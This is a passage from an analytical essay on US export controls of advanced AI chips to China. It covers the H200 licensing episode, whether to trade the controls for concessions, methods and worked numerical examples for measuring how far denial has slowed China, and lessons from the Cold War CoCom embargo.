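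For months, the approval led to few exports. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that he described the amount reaching mainland China and Hong Kong as very small. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, which suggests that he was not holding them up (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

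Much of the resistance came from Beijing. CSIS reports that the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and planned a cap on imports. In August, Beijing cleared the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, but only case by case. The American licences are understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of these chips must stay outside the mainland.

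Every version of the argument about addiction has a serious problem, because a seller cannot make a country dependent if its government sees the dependence coming and limits purchases. Some Chinese companies clearly still want the better chips, but Washington cannot count on their preferences to outweigh Beijing's instructions.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China. This was the company's choice, as the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) indicates. The announcement came the day after the government restricted remote access to American chips, and about a week after Huang resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Washington has not withdrawn its permission for the sales, so their end does not show a return to Sullivan's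 standard.

The remote-access rule is better evidence of a continued interest in denial, because the administration meant it to close a gap in the existing restrictions and offered China no terms for removing it. The administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he met Xi, although it could have kept it to bargain with or at least waited until after the meeting.

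Yet diplomacy may have slowed enforcement against Megaspeed. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reports. The Commerce and Justice departments instead said that investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. If Trump's explanation is correct, the wish for good relations with China can weaken denial even without a formal concession.

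### Whether to bargain with the controls

Some people in Washington think the controls should never be traded for concessions. Their best argument is that the sender gives up something permanent for a promise that the target can break. They also fear that any bargaining will tempt companies and foreign governments to wait for the next exemption. Congress could act on this view by taking decisions away from the president. Among the bills the Internet Governance Project lists, one would write into law the denial of advanced chips to adversaries, and another would require congressional oversight of licences.

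The rare-earth episode shows the risk of promising never to trade away an export control. If American factories run short of minerals for fighter jets, keeping the Affiliates Rule may weaken the American military more than it weakens China's. A government that had made that promise would have to accept the shortage or offer another concession, such as lower tariffs. Kilcrease suggests designing future controls to stay below the level likely to provoke a strong Chinese response. This would avoid some bad bargains, but it would also give Beijing some influence over how much technology the United States denies it.

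Others see the controls as useful leverage, and they can point to the minerals, which American companies did need. But the controls have produced few results if leverage is supposed to change Chinese policy. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who think Trump gained little from three meetings with Xi in 2026. So far the controls have mainly helped Washington undo Chinese countermeasures. That has some value, but the Affiliates Rule had itself provoked one of those countermeasures.

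The London think tank Chatham House is sceptical of both camps. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) argues that American chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers get chips past the controls, better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, and countries gain from using AI as well as from building the strongest model. The article accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and it recommends adding other measures, such as limits on computing power for training and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud.

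These are mostly arguments about denial, and they do not settle whether to bargain. Better algorithms help a developer with many chips as well as one with few, so they don't make chips unimportant. If the chokepoint really is weakening, a sender that wants something in exchange for it should bargain soon, while the target still cares. Chatham House's criticism of inconsistency is stronger. A government that withholds chips for the sake of a lead, then sells them for revenue, then tightens again will struggle to get the full benefit of either denial or leverage.

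### Why a target that expects containment holds out

Chinese leaders have long treated the controls as part of an effort to hold China back. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". Lamb (2022), a commentator writing for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, had already attributed the October 2022 US security strategy to a "Cold War mentality". Official language is now warmer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability", and that Xi urged both sides to address each other's concerns.

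American officials have rejected the accusation of containment. Sullivan said in April 2023 that the measures were tailored and not a "technology blockade". He had a point, since most trade between the two countries continued. But the Internet Governance Project also calls Biden's policy "containment", so the word is not only Chinese propaganda. A government that wants the largest possible lead in a technology intends to contain its rival in that technology, even if it leaves the rest of the rival's economy alone.

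What Beijing believes affects its willingness to concede. The earlier condition for giving in, C > V + R, assumed that the sender would lift the pressure in return. If p is the chance that it really will, the condition becomes

pC > V + R

This is why, in the hypothetical weapons dispute, a 30 percent chance that the sanctions would stay was enough to keep the government from yielding. Harsher chip controls raise C, but they may also convince Beijing that the controls are permanent, which would lower p.

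Beijing has good reasons to think that p is low. The United States is supposed to seek as large a lead as possible, so no particular lead would satisfy it. Congress may block whatever the president promises, and the next president may reverse it. If China expects years of rivalry, it also has more to lose by looking weak, so R is high. China got the Affiliates Rule suspended by retaliating and got access to the H200 without any announced concession, so it has little reason to conclude that giving up a programme is the way to win relief.

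If Beijing expects the controls to stay, the sensible response is to build its own chip industry. CSIS quotes the view that escaping the American "chokehold" matters more in the long run than "any temporary advances".

Small exchanges remain possible despite the distrust, because a government that suspends a rule for two months can restore it if the other side cheats. A demand that China give up an important technology programme requires more trust, because China would have to dismantle something valuable first and then rely on Washington to keep its word for years.

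## How to measure whether denial has succeeded

Denial doesn't require Beijing to trust Washington or concede anything. At any date t, the effect of the controls on China's capability is

effect(t) = U(t) − C(t)

U is the counterfactual capability, and C is the target's actual capability, which is also often hard to observe. Analysts can also express the effect as a percentage shortfall, (U − C) / U, or as a delay, which is how much later the target reaches a given capability than it would have without the controls. Much of the American debate is now about delay. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), people used to ask whether chip controls could contain China and now ask how long the controls can delay China from catching up.

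Analysts also have to say whether they mean the ability to use a technology or the ability to make it. Kilcrease cites an optimistic estimate that a Chinese EUV prototype could produce working chips by 2030, and concludes that China would probably need more than a decade to replace the ASML machines it could not buy. That would be a long delay in using EUV. But the controls also gave China more reason to develop its own machine, so they may have brought forward the date when it can make one.

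### The effect and the lead

Huawei's new phones with advanced Chinese-made chips persuaded some people that the controls had failed. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* quotes Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, as saying that the controls "are working because that chip is years behind what we have". But the US lead could have causes other than the controls.

In an invented example, the sender starts with 200 units of computing power and the target with 100, and both would grow by 50 percent a year without controls. At that rate the target would take 1.7 years to double, so the sender starts 1.7 years ahead. The controls then slow the target's growth to 30 percent. After four years the sender has 1,013 units, the target has 286, and the lead is 3.1 years. The controls caused only 1.4 years of that lead, so an official who credits them with all of it more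 than doubles their effect. If better research at home also raised the sender's growth to 80 percent, the lead would be larger, but the controls would have slowed the target's growth no more than before.

A government needs to know the effect of its controls to decide whether they are worth keeping, though it may reasonably care more about its lead, as Sullivan did when he called for the largest one possible. The research group Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's AI chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. To work out how much of that gap the controls caused, an analyst would have to estimate how good Huawei's chips would be if TSMC could still make them.

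### From undelivered goods to military strength

The most direct measure is the quantity of goods that the controls keep from the target. Customs records and licence decisions make this fairly easy to count, but they do not show whether the target got the goods elsewhere. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) estimates that American rules issued between 2020 and 2023 reduced US chip exports to China by 21 percent, but raised exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other producing countries by 66 percent. A count of American sales alone would miss that increase. The extra machines did not include EUV systems, however, so their total value is a poor guide to whether China obtained the machines that mattered most.

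Production costs show how much harder the target has to work. In a chip factory they depend heavily on yield, the share of the chips on a wafer that function. If defects fall on the wafer at random, then

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. Larger chips are therefore much more likely to fail. Epoch AI reports that Huawei replaced a design with two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each with one that uses two of about 400, probably to improve its yield. With an invented defect rate of 0.3 per square centimetre, this would raise the yield of each piece from 14 to 30 percent. A higher yield can thus mean that the factory has improved or that the designers have settled for a smaller chip.

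AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without sanctions. The higher price counts as denial only if it causes companies to buy less computing power.

The amount of computing power is closer to what the sender wants to limit. Since chips differ greatly in quality, analysts weight each type by its performance, often relative to Nvidia's H100:

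total = Σ (number of chips of each type × performance relative to an H100)

Weighting chips by computing power makes a large difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but that these will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. Even this measure describes theoretical performance. It leaves out software quality and memory speed, and it counts chips that nobody is using. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be idle.

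Another measure of quality compares the best chip with the best one the rules allow exporters to sell. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the recent easing of American policy shrinks this gap from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. They also find that the speed of Nvidia's chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the gap has fallen from about 6.5 years of progress to about 2.6. But this gap measures how strict the rule is. A target's chips may be better than the rule allows, because some buyers smuggle, or worse, because its own government restricts purchases, as with the H200.

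The performance of AI systems is a measure even closer to the sender's purpose. In written testimony for a congressional committee, Kyle Chan put China's best models several months or more behind the American frontier. Chan attributes Chinese AI companies' shortage of computing power to both American controls and a lack of capital, so the gap may not be due to the controls alone. Test scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. A country with few chips might train an excellent model but be unable to offer it widely.

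The final measure is military effect, meaning whether the target's weapons, planning or intelligence are worse than they would have been without the controls. Many controls are meant to have this effect, but it is hard to estimate because armed forces hide their weaknesses and many weapons run on old or ordinary chips. Estimates can therefore depend on one doubtful assumption. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) describes a 1980s claim that an illegal sale of machine tools to the Soviet Union had caused $30 billion of damage. The figure was based mainly on the assumption that the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines.

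### How a shortage can disappear along the way

A hypothetical country owns 1 million AI chips and would have imported another million this year. New controls block 800,000 of the imports. The country smuggles in 200,000 chips and makes 200,000 more than it had planned, so it ends the year with 1.6 million instead of 2 million. Its leading AI company still gets the 300,000 chips it needs for its largest model, and the army gets the 20,000 it asked for.

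The controls have cut legal imports by 80 percent, new chips by 40 percent and the country's total computing power by 20 percent. They have not affected its best model or its army, because smaller companies and universities bear the whole shortage. Someone judging the controls by customs data would therefore call them a great success, even though someone assessing the army would call them a failure. But if the controls last, the shortfall in total computing power will grow towards 40 percent as the old chips wear out, and protecting the favoured users may become harder.

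Better methods can also make up for scarce chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many known improvements in AI methods researchers could still have discovered if regulators had capped the computing power they could use. It concludes that caps alone would be unlikely to slow such discoveries dramatically, and that American hardware controls are unlikely to slow them in rival countries. But discovering a method takes less computing power than using it at full scale. Roughly speaking, what a developer can achieve depends on

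effective computing power = efficiency of the methods × physical computing power

The controls can still limit the scale of training and use, even if the target's researchers keep finding new ideas at about the same rate as before.

AI Frontiers judged in July 2025 that the controls had severely hindered Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models. Both can be true because Chinese companies could use foreign chips, smuggled chips and better methods to improve their models.

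A control can also do better on a later measure than on an earlier one. A target might import every machine it wants and still make few chips because the control bars the supplier's engineers from repairing the machines.

### One path and three verdicts

In the invented example of the lead, the target grew more slowly for four years. Suppose now that its domestic suppliers then mature, and its capacity grows by 60 percent a year from that point on. Without controls it would have kept growing by 50 percent. For the first four years,

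U(t) = 100 × 1.5^t and C(t) = 100 × 1.3^t

and after that,

C(t) = 286 × 1.6^(t − 4)

| Year | Capacity without controls | Capacity with controls | Shortfall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 169 | 25% | 0.7 years |
| 4 | 506 | 286 | 44% | 1.4 years |
| 8 | 2,563 | 1,872 | 27% | 0.8 years |
| 12 | 12,975 | 12,267 | 5% | 0.1 years |
| 15 | 43,789 | 50,245 | None; 15% more | None; 0.3 years early |

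Without controls, the target would have reached its year 4 capacity of 286 after about 2.6 years (the solution to 100 × 1.5^x = 286). It took 4 years with them, so the delay is about 1.4 years.

When an industry grows this fast, a short delay produces a large shortfall. In year 4, the target is only 17 months behind, but it has little more than half the capacity it would have had without the controls. A supporter of the controls can rightly cite the shortfall to call them a success, while another analyst can rightly cite the delay to call their effect modest.

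From year 5, the target grows faster than it would have without the controls, so a critic who looks at growth rates will say that the controls are backfiring. The target is still far less capable in year 5 than it would have been. If the faster growth lasts, its capacity passes the uncontrolled path near year 13, and the controls have then backfired by that measure too. If capacity means chips made per year, the total made since the controls began catches up with the uncontrolled total in year 15.

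The capacity shortfall grows from 221 units in year 4 to 975 in year 10 in absolute terms, but shrinks from 44 to 17 percent in relative terms. An observer who ignores the counterfactual will see that the target's capacity nearly tripled in the first four years and conclude that the controls did nothing.

The date that matters depends on the sender's purpose. If the sender expects a decisive military or technological contest within five years, controls that cause a large shortfall in year 4 are worthwhile even if they make the rival stronger in year 15. If it expects the rivalry to last many decades, the same controls are a mistake unless it can use the early years to gain a lasting advantage.

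The crossing near year 13 also depends on the target sustaining 60 percent growth for nine years. If growth falls back to 50 percent after year 8, the target never catches up, and the 27 percent shortfall and the 0.8-year delay become permanent. A burst of fast growth after a control is therefore weak evidence that the target will end up ahead.

The guess about U matters just as much, because it changes the estimated shortfall even when the target's actual progress is the same. If the target would have grown by only 40 percent a year without controls, the shortfall in year 4 is 26 percent instead of 44 percent, and the target passes the uncontrolled path soon after year 6. If it would have grown by 30 percent anyway, the controls had no effect in the first four years.

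### Estimating what would have happened

One way to estimate the counterfactual is to find something similar that the rule did not affect. Researchers compare the two groups before and after:

effect = change in the controlled group − change in the comparison group

In 2006 the US government drafted a rule that would require exporters to get a licence to sell products in 77 categories to China if the products might have a military use. It dropped 18 of the categories before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

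The affected firms' imports of controlled products from all countries fell by 55 percent relative to those of the comparison firms, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost American goods. But the affected firms increased their spending on research and development by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Among their Chinese suppliers, patent applications related to the controlled products more than quadrupled. The rule succeeded if success means keeping goods from the affected firms, but the rise in research suggests that it may have backfired later. The study doesn't show whether it did, because a patent application is not a working product, and firms may have needed the extra research just to regain what they had lost.

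The comparison is unusually good, but officials did not choose the 18 products at random. They considered how useful each product was to the military, how much of it the United States exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere, so firms that imported the two kinds of products might have developed differently anyway. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing firms in the same county and adjusting for their earlier growth, research and patents.

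In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compare firms on the Entity List with unlisted firms. They find that a listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 percent, its employment by 33 percent and its assets by 36 percent, but did not significantly affect its solvency. This is good evidence that listings hurt the listed firms, but much weaker evidence that they hurt China's capability, because the business may move to other firms. Suppose a listed firm's sales fall from 100 to 60 while an unlisted Chinese rival's rise from 100 to 140. The comparison gives an effect of −80, even though the two firms' combined sales have not changed. Albertson and colleagues also note that their data do not systematically show whether listed firms set up new companies to get around the restrictions.

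Bonnet and colleagues studied products instead of firms. They compared exports of restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports to China of chip-related products that the rules did not cover. These comparisons guard against mistaking a worldwide slump, or a general change in Chinese demand, for an effect of the rules. But customs categories are broad, so they can mix restricted machines with older ones that companies could still sell freely.

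A comparison group is hardest to find when the question is about a whole country, because there is no second China without controls. Researchers can instead extend the trend from before the rule, which is simple but risky. The same study shows that American chip exports to China began to decline in the second half of 2021, about a year before the broad controls of October 2022. A researcher who simply compared 2021 with 2023 would have attributed to the controls a decline that began before them.

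Government support also makes past trends less reliable. According to CSIS, China began its most ambitious effort to build up its chip industry in 2014 and 2015, with a target of meeting 70 percent of its chip needs at home by the end of 2025. Public funding for the effort has reached an estimated $150 billion. If this money would have sped up Chinese chipmaking even without the controls, an estimate of U based on an older trend will be too low and will understate the delay. Subsidies that Beijing added because of the controls raise C but not U, so they reduce the effect of the controls. An analyst therefore has to separate these subsidies from those that China would have provided anyway.

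Stockpiling distorts both import and production figures. If a target rushes to buy before a rule takes effect, imports are unusually high before the rule and low after it, so the rule seems to block more goods than it does. The stockpile then keeps factories and data centres running for a while, so the rule seems to affect production less than it eventually will. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, the Commerce Department tried to limit stockpiling in 2022 by publishing its rules in a way that let it enforce them before the public comment period ended.

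Engineering estimates start from the parts and machines that production requires. Epoch AI forecast Huawei's output by adding up the memory Huawei could get from each source and calculating how many AI chips that memory would support. This approach can reveal a bottleneck that does not appear in trade statistics, but every step needs an assumption. About a third of the chips in the 2026 forecast depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, which outsiders can only estimate.

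AI Frontiers used similar reasoning to describe a world without controls, in which SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. With more government money, SMIC would likely have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. The claim about the first machine is well founded, since the Dutch government blocked an actual order. The later claims are plausible, but they assume SMIC would have quickly mastered a process that only a few companies have mastered.

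Smuggling is a problem for every method that relies on official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had received between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of smuggled computing power by the end of 2025. Researchers can look for signs of smuggling by comparing the records of two trading partners. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling, although countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

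Because of the secrecy, even C is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented foreign capacity to estimate China's AI computing power at 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second estimate, based on how much computing China's AI companies seem to need, came to 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second analyst already knew the first result and relied more on guesswork. ChinaTalk is confident only that its estimate is within an order of magnitude of the true figure. An error that large would be bigger than any effect in the invented example.

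CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cautions against arguing from examples such as a new phone or an impressive AI model. Chinese companies also rose quickly in solar panels and electric cars, where no comparable controls pushed them to do so. Fast progress in chips therefore doesn't by itself show that the controls caused it.

### An argument that can't lose

If nobody can observe U, defenders of a control can answer every Chinese advance by saying it would have come sooner without the control. Kilcrease makes this argument about the advanced chip in Huawei's 2023 phone and the AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, writing that Chinese firms would probably have advanced faster with legal access to Western technology. That is quite likely true, but a defender could say the same about any Chinese product, however good, so the argument alone cannot show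 that the controls are worth keeping. Pape's complaint about Baldwin's standard, that no policy could fail it, applies here too.

Critics can make the opposite argument, which is just as hard to disprove. Whenever China falls short, they can say that the controls have spurred it to work harder and that the results will come later.

The solution is for both sides to commit to a standard for judging the controls before the results are in. Kilcrease proposes that every campaign of economic pressure should have a "theory of failure", a set of conditions, fixed in advance, under which the government will conclude that the campaign is not working. These conditions should cover both whether the pressure has the intended economic effect and whether that effect serves the wider goal. Kilcrease also wants the government to review each campaign annually and adjust or remove pressure where the review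 justifies it. For denial, a government would have to state the delay it expects, the date by which it will check, and the greatest losses it is willing to accept.

Nobody can observe what the target would have done without controls, but the reasoning of those who defend the controls can still be tested. Anyone who forecasts the target's output without controls must have some theory of how its industry develops, and should be able to use the same theory to forecast its output under controls, which can be compared with what happens. Suppose officials expect the target to reach 280 units by year 4 under controls, and it reaches 450. The controls may have leaked, or the target's engineers may be better than officials thought. If the engineers are better, the forecast without controls was probably too low as well, so the result doesn't prove that the controls did nothing. But officials would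 need a new argument to keep claiming the benefits they promised.

A government could publish something like the following before it imposes a control on chipmaking machines. The numbers are invented and use the growth rates from the earlier example.

| Part of the test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Capability | Total performance of the AI chips made each year in the target's own factories, set at 100 when the control begins |
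| Forecast without the control | Growth of 50 percent a year |
| Required delay | At least one year, so production may not exceed 338 in year 4 or 1,709 in year 8 |
| Wider goal | A named military system enters service at least a year later than forecast |
| Cost ceiling | Companies in the sender and its allies lose no more than $5 billion in sales a year |
| Failure | Production exceeds a limit, the military system is less than a year late, or costs exceed the ceiling two years in a row |
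| Consequence | The control expires after six months unless the legislature renews it with a new test |

The limit for each production check is what the target would have produced one year earlier without the control. Without the control, the target would produce 338 in year 3, so if it produces no more than that in year 4, it is at least a year behind. In the worked example, it produces 286 in year 4 and 1,872 in year 8. The control would therefore pass the production check in year 4 but fail it in year 8, even though production would still be 27 percent lower than without the control. If the government could choose its measure in year 8, it could cite that shortfall to justify keeping the control.

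The forecast is the easiest part to manipulate. With expected growth of 40 percent, the limit in year 4 would be 274, and the control would fail immediately. With 60 percent, the limit would be a generous 410. An independent body should therefore make the forecast, give its reasons, and say in advance how to count smuggled parts and what happens if the government tightens the control halfway through.

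If a control fails the test, the government has to reconsider it, but whether to lift or strengthen it depends partly on how the target got its machines. If the target used a loophole, closing the loophole may be better than lifting the control. If it learned to build its own machines, a stricter ban on foreign ones will accomplish little.

If the sender publishes the conditions, the target could try to influence the verdict. A government that knows its rival will give up if production exceeds 338 has an incentive to exaggerate its output. A government that benefits from the control, perhaps because it protects domestic chipmakers from competition, might hide its progress instead. The sender could keep the exact limits secret and share them only with a legislative committee, but this would make it harder for the public and allies to check the sender's claims.

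Formal evaluations of export controls have been rare. US senators Romney and Hassan asked GAO in January 2024 to assess how effective the chip controls were, more than a year after the October 2022 rules (Romney and Hassan 2024). GAO's later review describes how the Commerce Department developed the rules, worked with other agencies and dealt with industry's concerns. This helps judge how well officials carried out the policy, but evaluating denial also requires a forecast of what China would have achieved without the controls, preferably written before anyone knows the outcome.

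## What earlier technology embargoes achieved

The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc lasted 45 years, but AFSA finds little hard evidence, contemporary or later, of what it achieved. Historians have expert guesses, Soviet documents that a spy passed to the West, and one illegal sale that made Soviet submarines quieter. They also have plenty of evidence that Soviet factories made poor use of Western technology, which makes it harder to attribute the Soviet Union's technological lag to the embargo.

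### How CoCom worked

CoCom was a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Its members kept its existence secret. Delegates met in Paris and drew up lists of munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. They all had to agree before adding or removing anything. Each government then put the lists into its own law and policed its own companies.

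A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask for an exception, and any other member could veto the request. Kilcrease points out that this made governments wary of listing items. A government could refuse to list a machine if it thought its companies might one day want to sell it and Washington would block the sale. The United States responded by controlling more goods on its own, and foreign firms sometimes took the business.

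CoCom could not punish members that broke its rules. A 1951 American law provided for cutting off American aid to them, but no president ever did so. In the early 1980s, Washington applied its own controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the controls, and Washington gave way.

The system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the members kept to a narrow strategic embargo. In the 1970s, when relations were friendlier, members, including the United States, requested thousands of exceptions each year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

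### The Bucy Report

In February 1976 a panel of American executives and officials, chaired by J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, proposed a different way to decide what to withhold. Its findings, published as the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy Report. The panel studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as chips, and concluded that in all four industries, knowing how to design and make a product mattered far more than having it. A country that learns to build jet engines can go on improving them, and the seller cannot take that knowledge back.

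The panel ranked 17 ways of passing on technology. Turnkey factories, which a foreign firm builds and hands over ready to run, came first, along with licences that include extensive teaching. Trade exhibits came last, and plain product sales ranked only slightly higher. Engineers who took a product apart rarely learned how its maker currently produced it, so the panel wanted to lift controls on most products. It would have kept them on products of direct military value and on "keystone" equipment, such as the one special machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary machines.

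The aim was to protect American lead time, and the panel's advice depended on how the United States had got ahead. If both countries were advancing by the same small steps, the gap would gradually narrow regardless of controls, and the panel advised officials to withhold a technology only until it was of little use to the buyer. If the United States had made a revolutionary advance, the panel advised them to withhold every key part of it.

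The panel also sketched two curves, one showing how fast a country might progress with foreign teachers and the other how fast a capable country might progress with only its own research. The gap between them is essentially the effect of denial, U − C. The curves were illustrations, and the panel did not estimate the gap for any real technology.

The Pentagon used the report to draw up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including sensors and computer networks. Bucy's panel had hoped for fewer controls on products and stricter ones on know-how, but American controls grew. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on restricting personal computers, although The Economist pointed out that anybody could buy one at "a thousand different places".

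### Guesses about the Soviet lag

Most estimates of CoCom's effect combine an estimate of how far behind the Soviet Union was with a judgment about how much the embargo contributed. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno collect several in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, judged in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Mountain had also sat on Bucy's panel and knew the subject well, but he was assessing a policy he ran. "Contributed to" could also mean that the controls accounted for a month of the lead or nearly all of it.

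Philip Hanson, who wrote a detailed study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. He thought it had helped to delay Soviet progress. Delay is the right test for denial, but his conclusion was again a judgement.

The CIA was more pessimistic about export controls. According to AFSA, CIA economist James Noren later recalled that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about them. The United States often failed to get other suppliers to cooperate, and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc. In its 1986 assessment of the Soviet chip industry, the agency said export controls were only "possibly" a cause of the lag and blamed Soviet production and management more.

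| Source | Date of the lead | American lead in electronics or chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 1978 | 2–5 years |
| Pentagon, using Soviet documents | Mid-1970s | 10–12 years |
| Pentagon, using Soviet documents | Mid-1980s | 4–6 years |
| CIA | 1986 | 8–9 years |

These estimates of the lag are inconsistent. The Pentagon's later estimate for the 1970s is at least twice Mountain's, and the CIA's figure for 1986 is well above the Pentagon's for about the same time. They may have measured different things, such as the best chip a laboratory could make and the ordinary output of a factory. But if experts disagreed this much about the lag, which they could at least partly observe, they had little hope of measuring how much of it the embargo caused.

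The Pentagon said the lead had fallen from 10–12 years to 4–6 because of Soviet spying. Its evidence came from an engineer in the KGB branch that collected foreign technology. The engineer's papers became known by the code name Farewell. According to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, they indicate that Soviet collectors met more than 3,500 specific requests from industrial ministries between 1976 and 1980. The Soviets estimated that about 70 percent of the items they acquired in the West were under export control.

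By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. Soviet acquisition of controlled technology was a serious leak in the embargo, but it also suggests that the controls covered things the Soviet Union badly wanted and had to work to get.

The Defense Department estimated that free access to the embargoed technology would have saved the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have had to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to match the Soviet gains, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Both ends of the second range are exactly 14.6 times the first, so officials appear to have multiplied one rough guess by a fixed factor. The Soviet savings are also small for a country that, by the CIA's estimate, spent 14 to 16 percent of its national product on defence.

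The controls also cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate cited in *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. On a simple comparison with the Pentagon's figures, the embargo was worth that cost at the top of the Pentagon's range and a waste of money at the bottom.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had reached much the same view in 1983, when it wrote that every export control policy brings "undeniable costs" and "uncertain benefits". The size of the costs was also uncertain. The National Academies noted that the control list and the trade statistics used different categories, so analysts could not readily work out how much the controls had reduced exports.

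### Quieter submarines

One illegal sale is better evidence than any of these estimates, because it lifted the embargo for one kind of machine and left the rest in place. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. The Japanese machine tools cost $17 million. A shipyard in Leningrad used the equipment to make quieter submarine propellers. In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered the new propellers, which were more sophisticated than any the Soviet Union had made before. NATO now found the submarines much harder to track.

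The sale was a failure of enforcement, but also some of the best evidence that CoCom had been denying the Soviet Union something, because Soviet engineers made propellers this good only after they had the machines. The machines fit the Bucy panel's idea of a keystone very well, since the shipyard could already build nuclear submarines but lacked one way of shaping metal.

The effect is hard to isolate in this case, though. French firms had already sold the Soviet Union similar machines, and those may account for some of the improvement. A submarine's noise also depends on its machinery and hull. Nobody has a reliable figure for the damage, since the $30 billion estimate rested on one doubtful assumption.

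The French sales also help explain the Japanese one. Toshiba had previously turned the Soviet buyers down, but changed its mind after learning that French competitors were breaking the rules. A company that obeys an embargo while its rivals ignore it loses the sale without making anyone safer. France defended its sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been "in vogue", and that CoCom "did not work very well".

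### Technology the Soviet Union could not use

Many economists and historians give the embargo little role in explaining the Soviet lag. In their view, the Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology but was bad at using it and spreading it between factories.

Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, and a new machine interrupted production while workers learned to use it. The manager gained little if the machine eventually worked well. According to a history published by the CIA, a 1977 agency paper found that attempts to reform Soviet research had failed because managers resisted new technology. Hanson found plant managers so reluctant to act on their own that they made British suppliers of chemical equipment rewrite an instruction to open a valve, specifying both hands and three anticlockwise turns.

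Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand on tracing paper. Soviet engineers also took so long to fully reproduce a Western plant that Western companies were using something better by the time the copy was finished.

The photocopiers and the chemical equipment were legal purchases, so the embargo cannot explain why they did so little good. They suggest that the Soviet Union would have lagged even with free trade, and this reduces the credit due to CoCom. A rough way to see how much is to write

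gain from foreign technology = technologies obtained × share put to use

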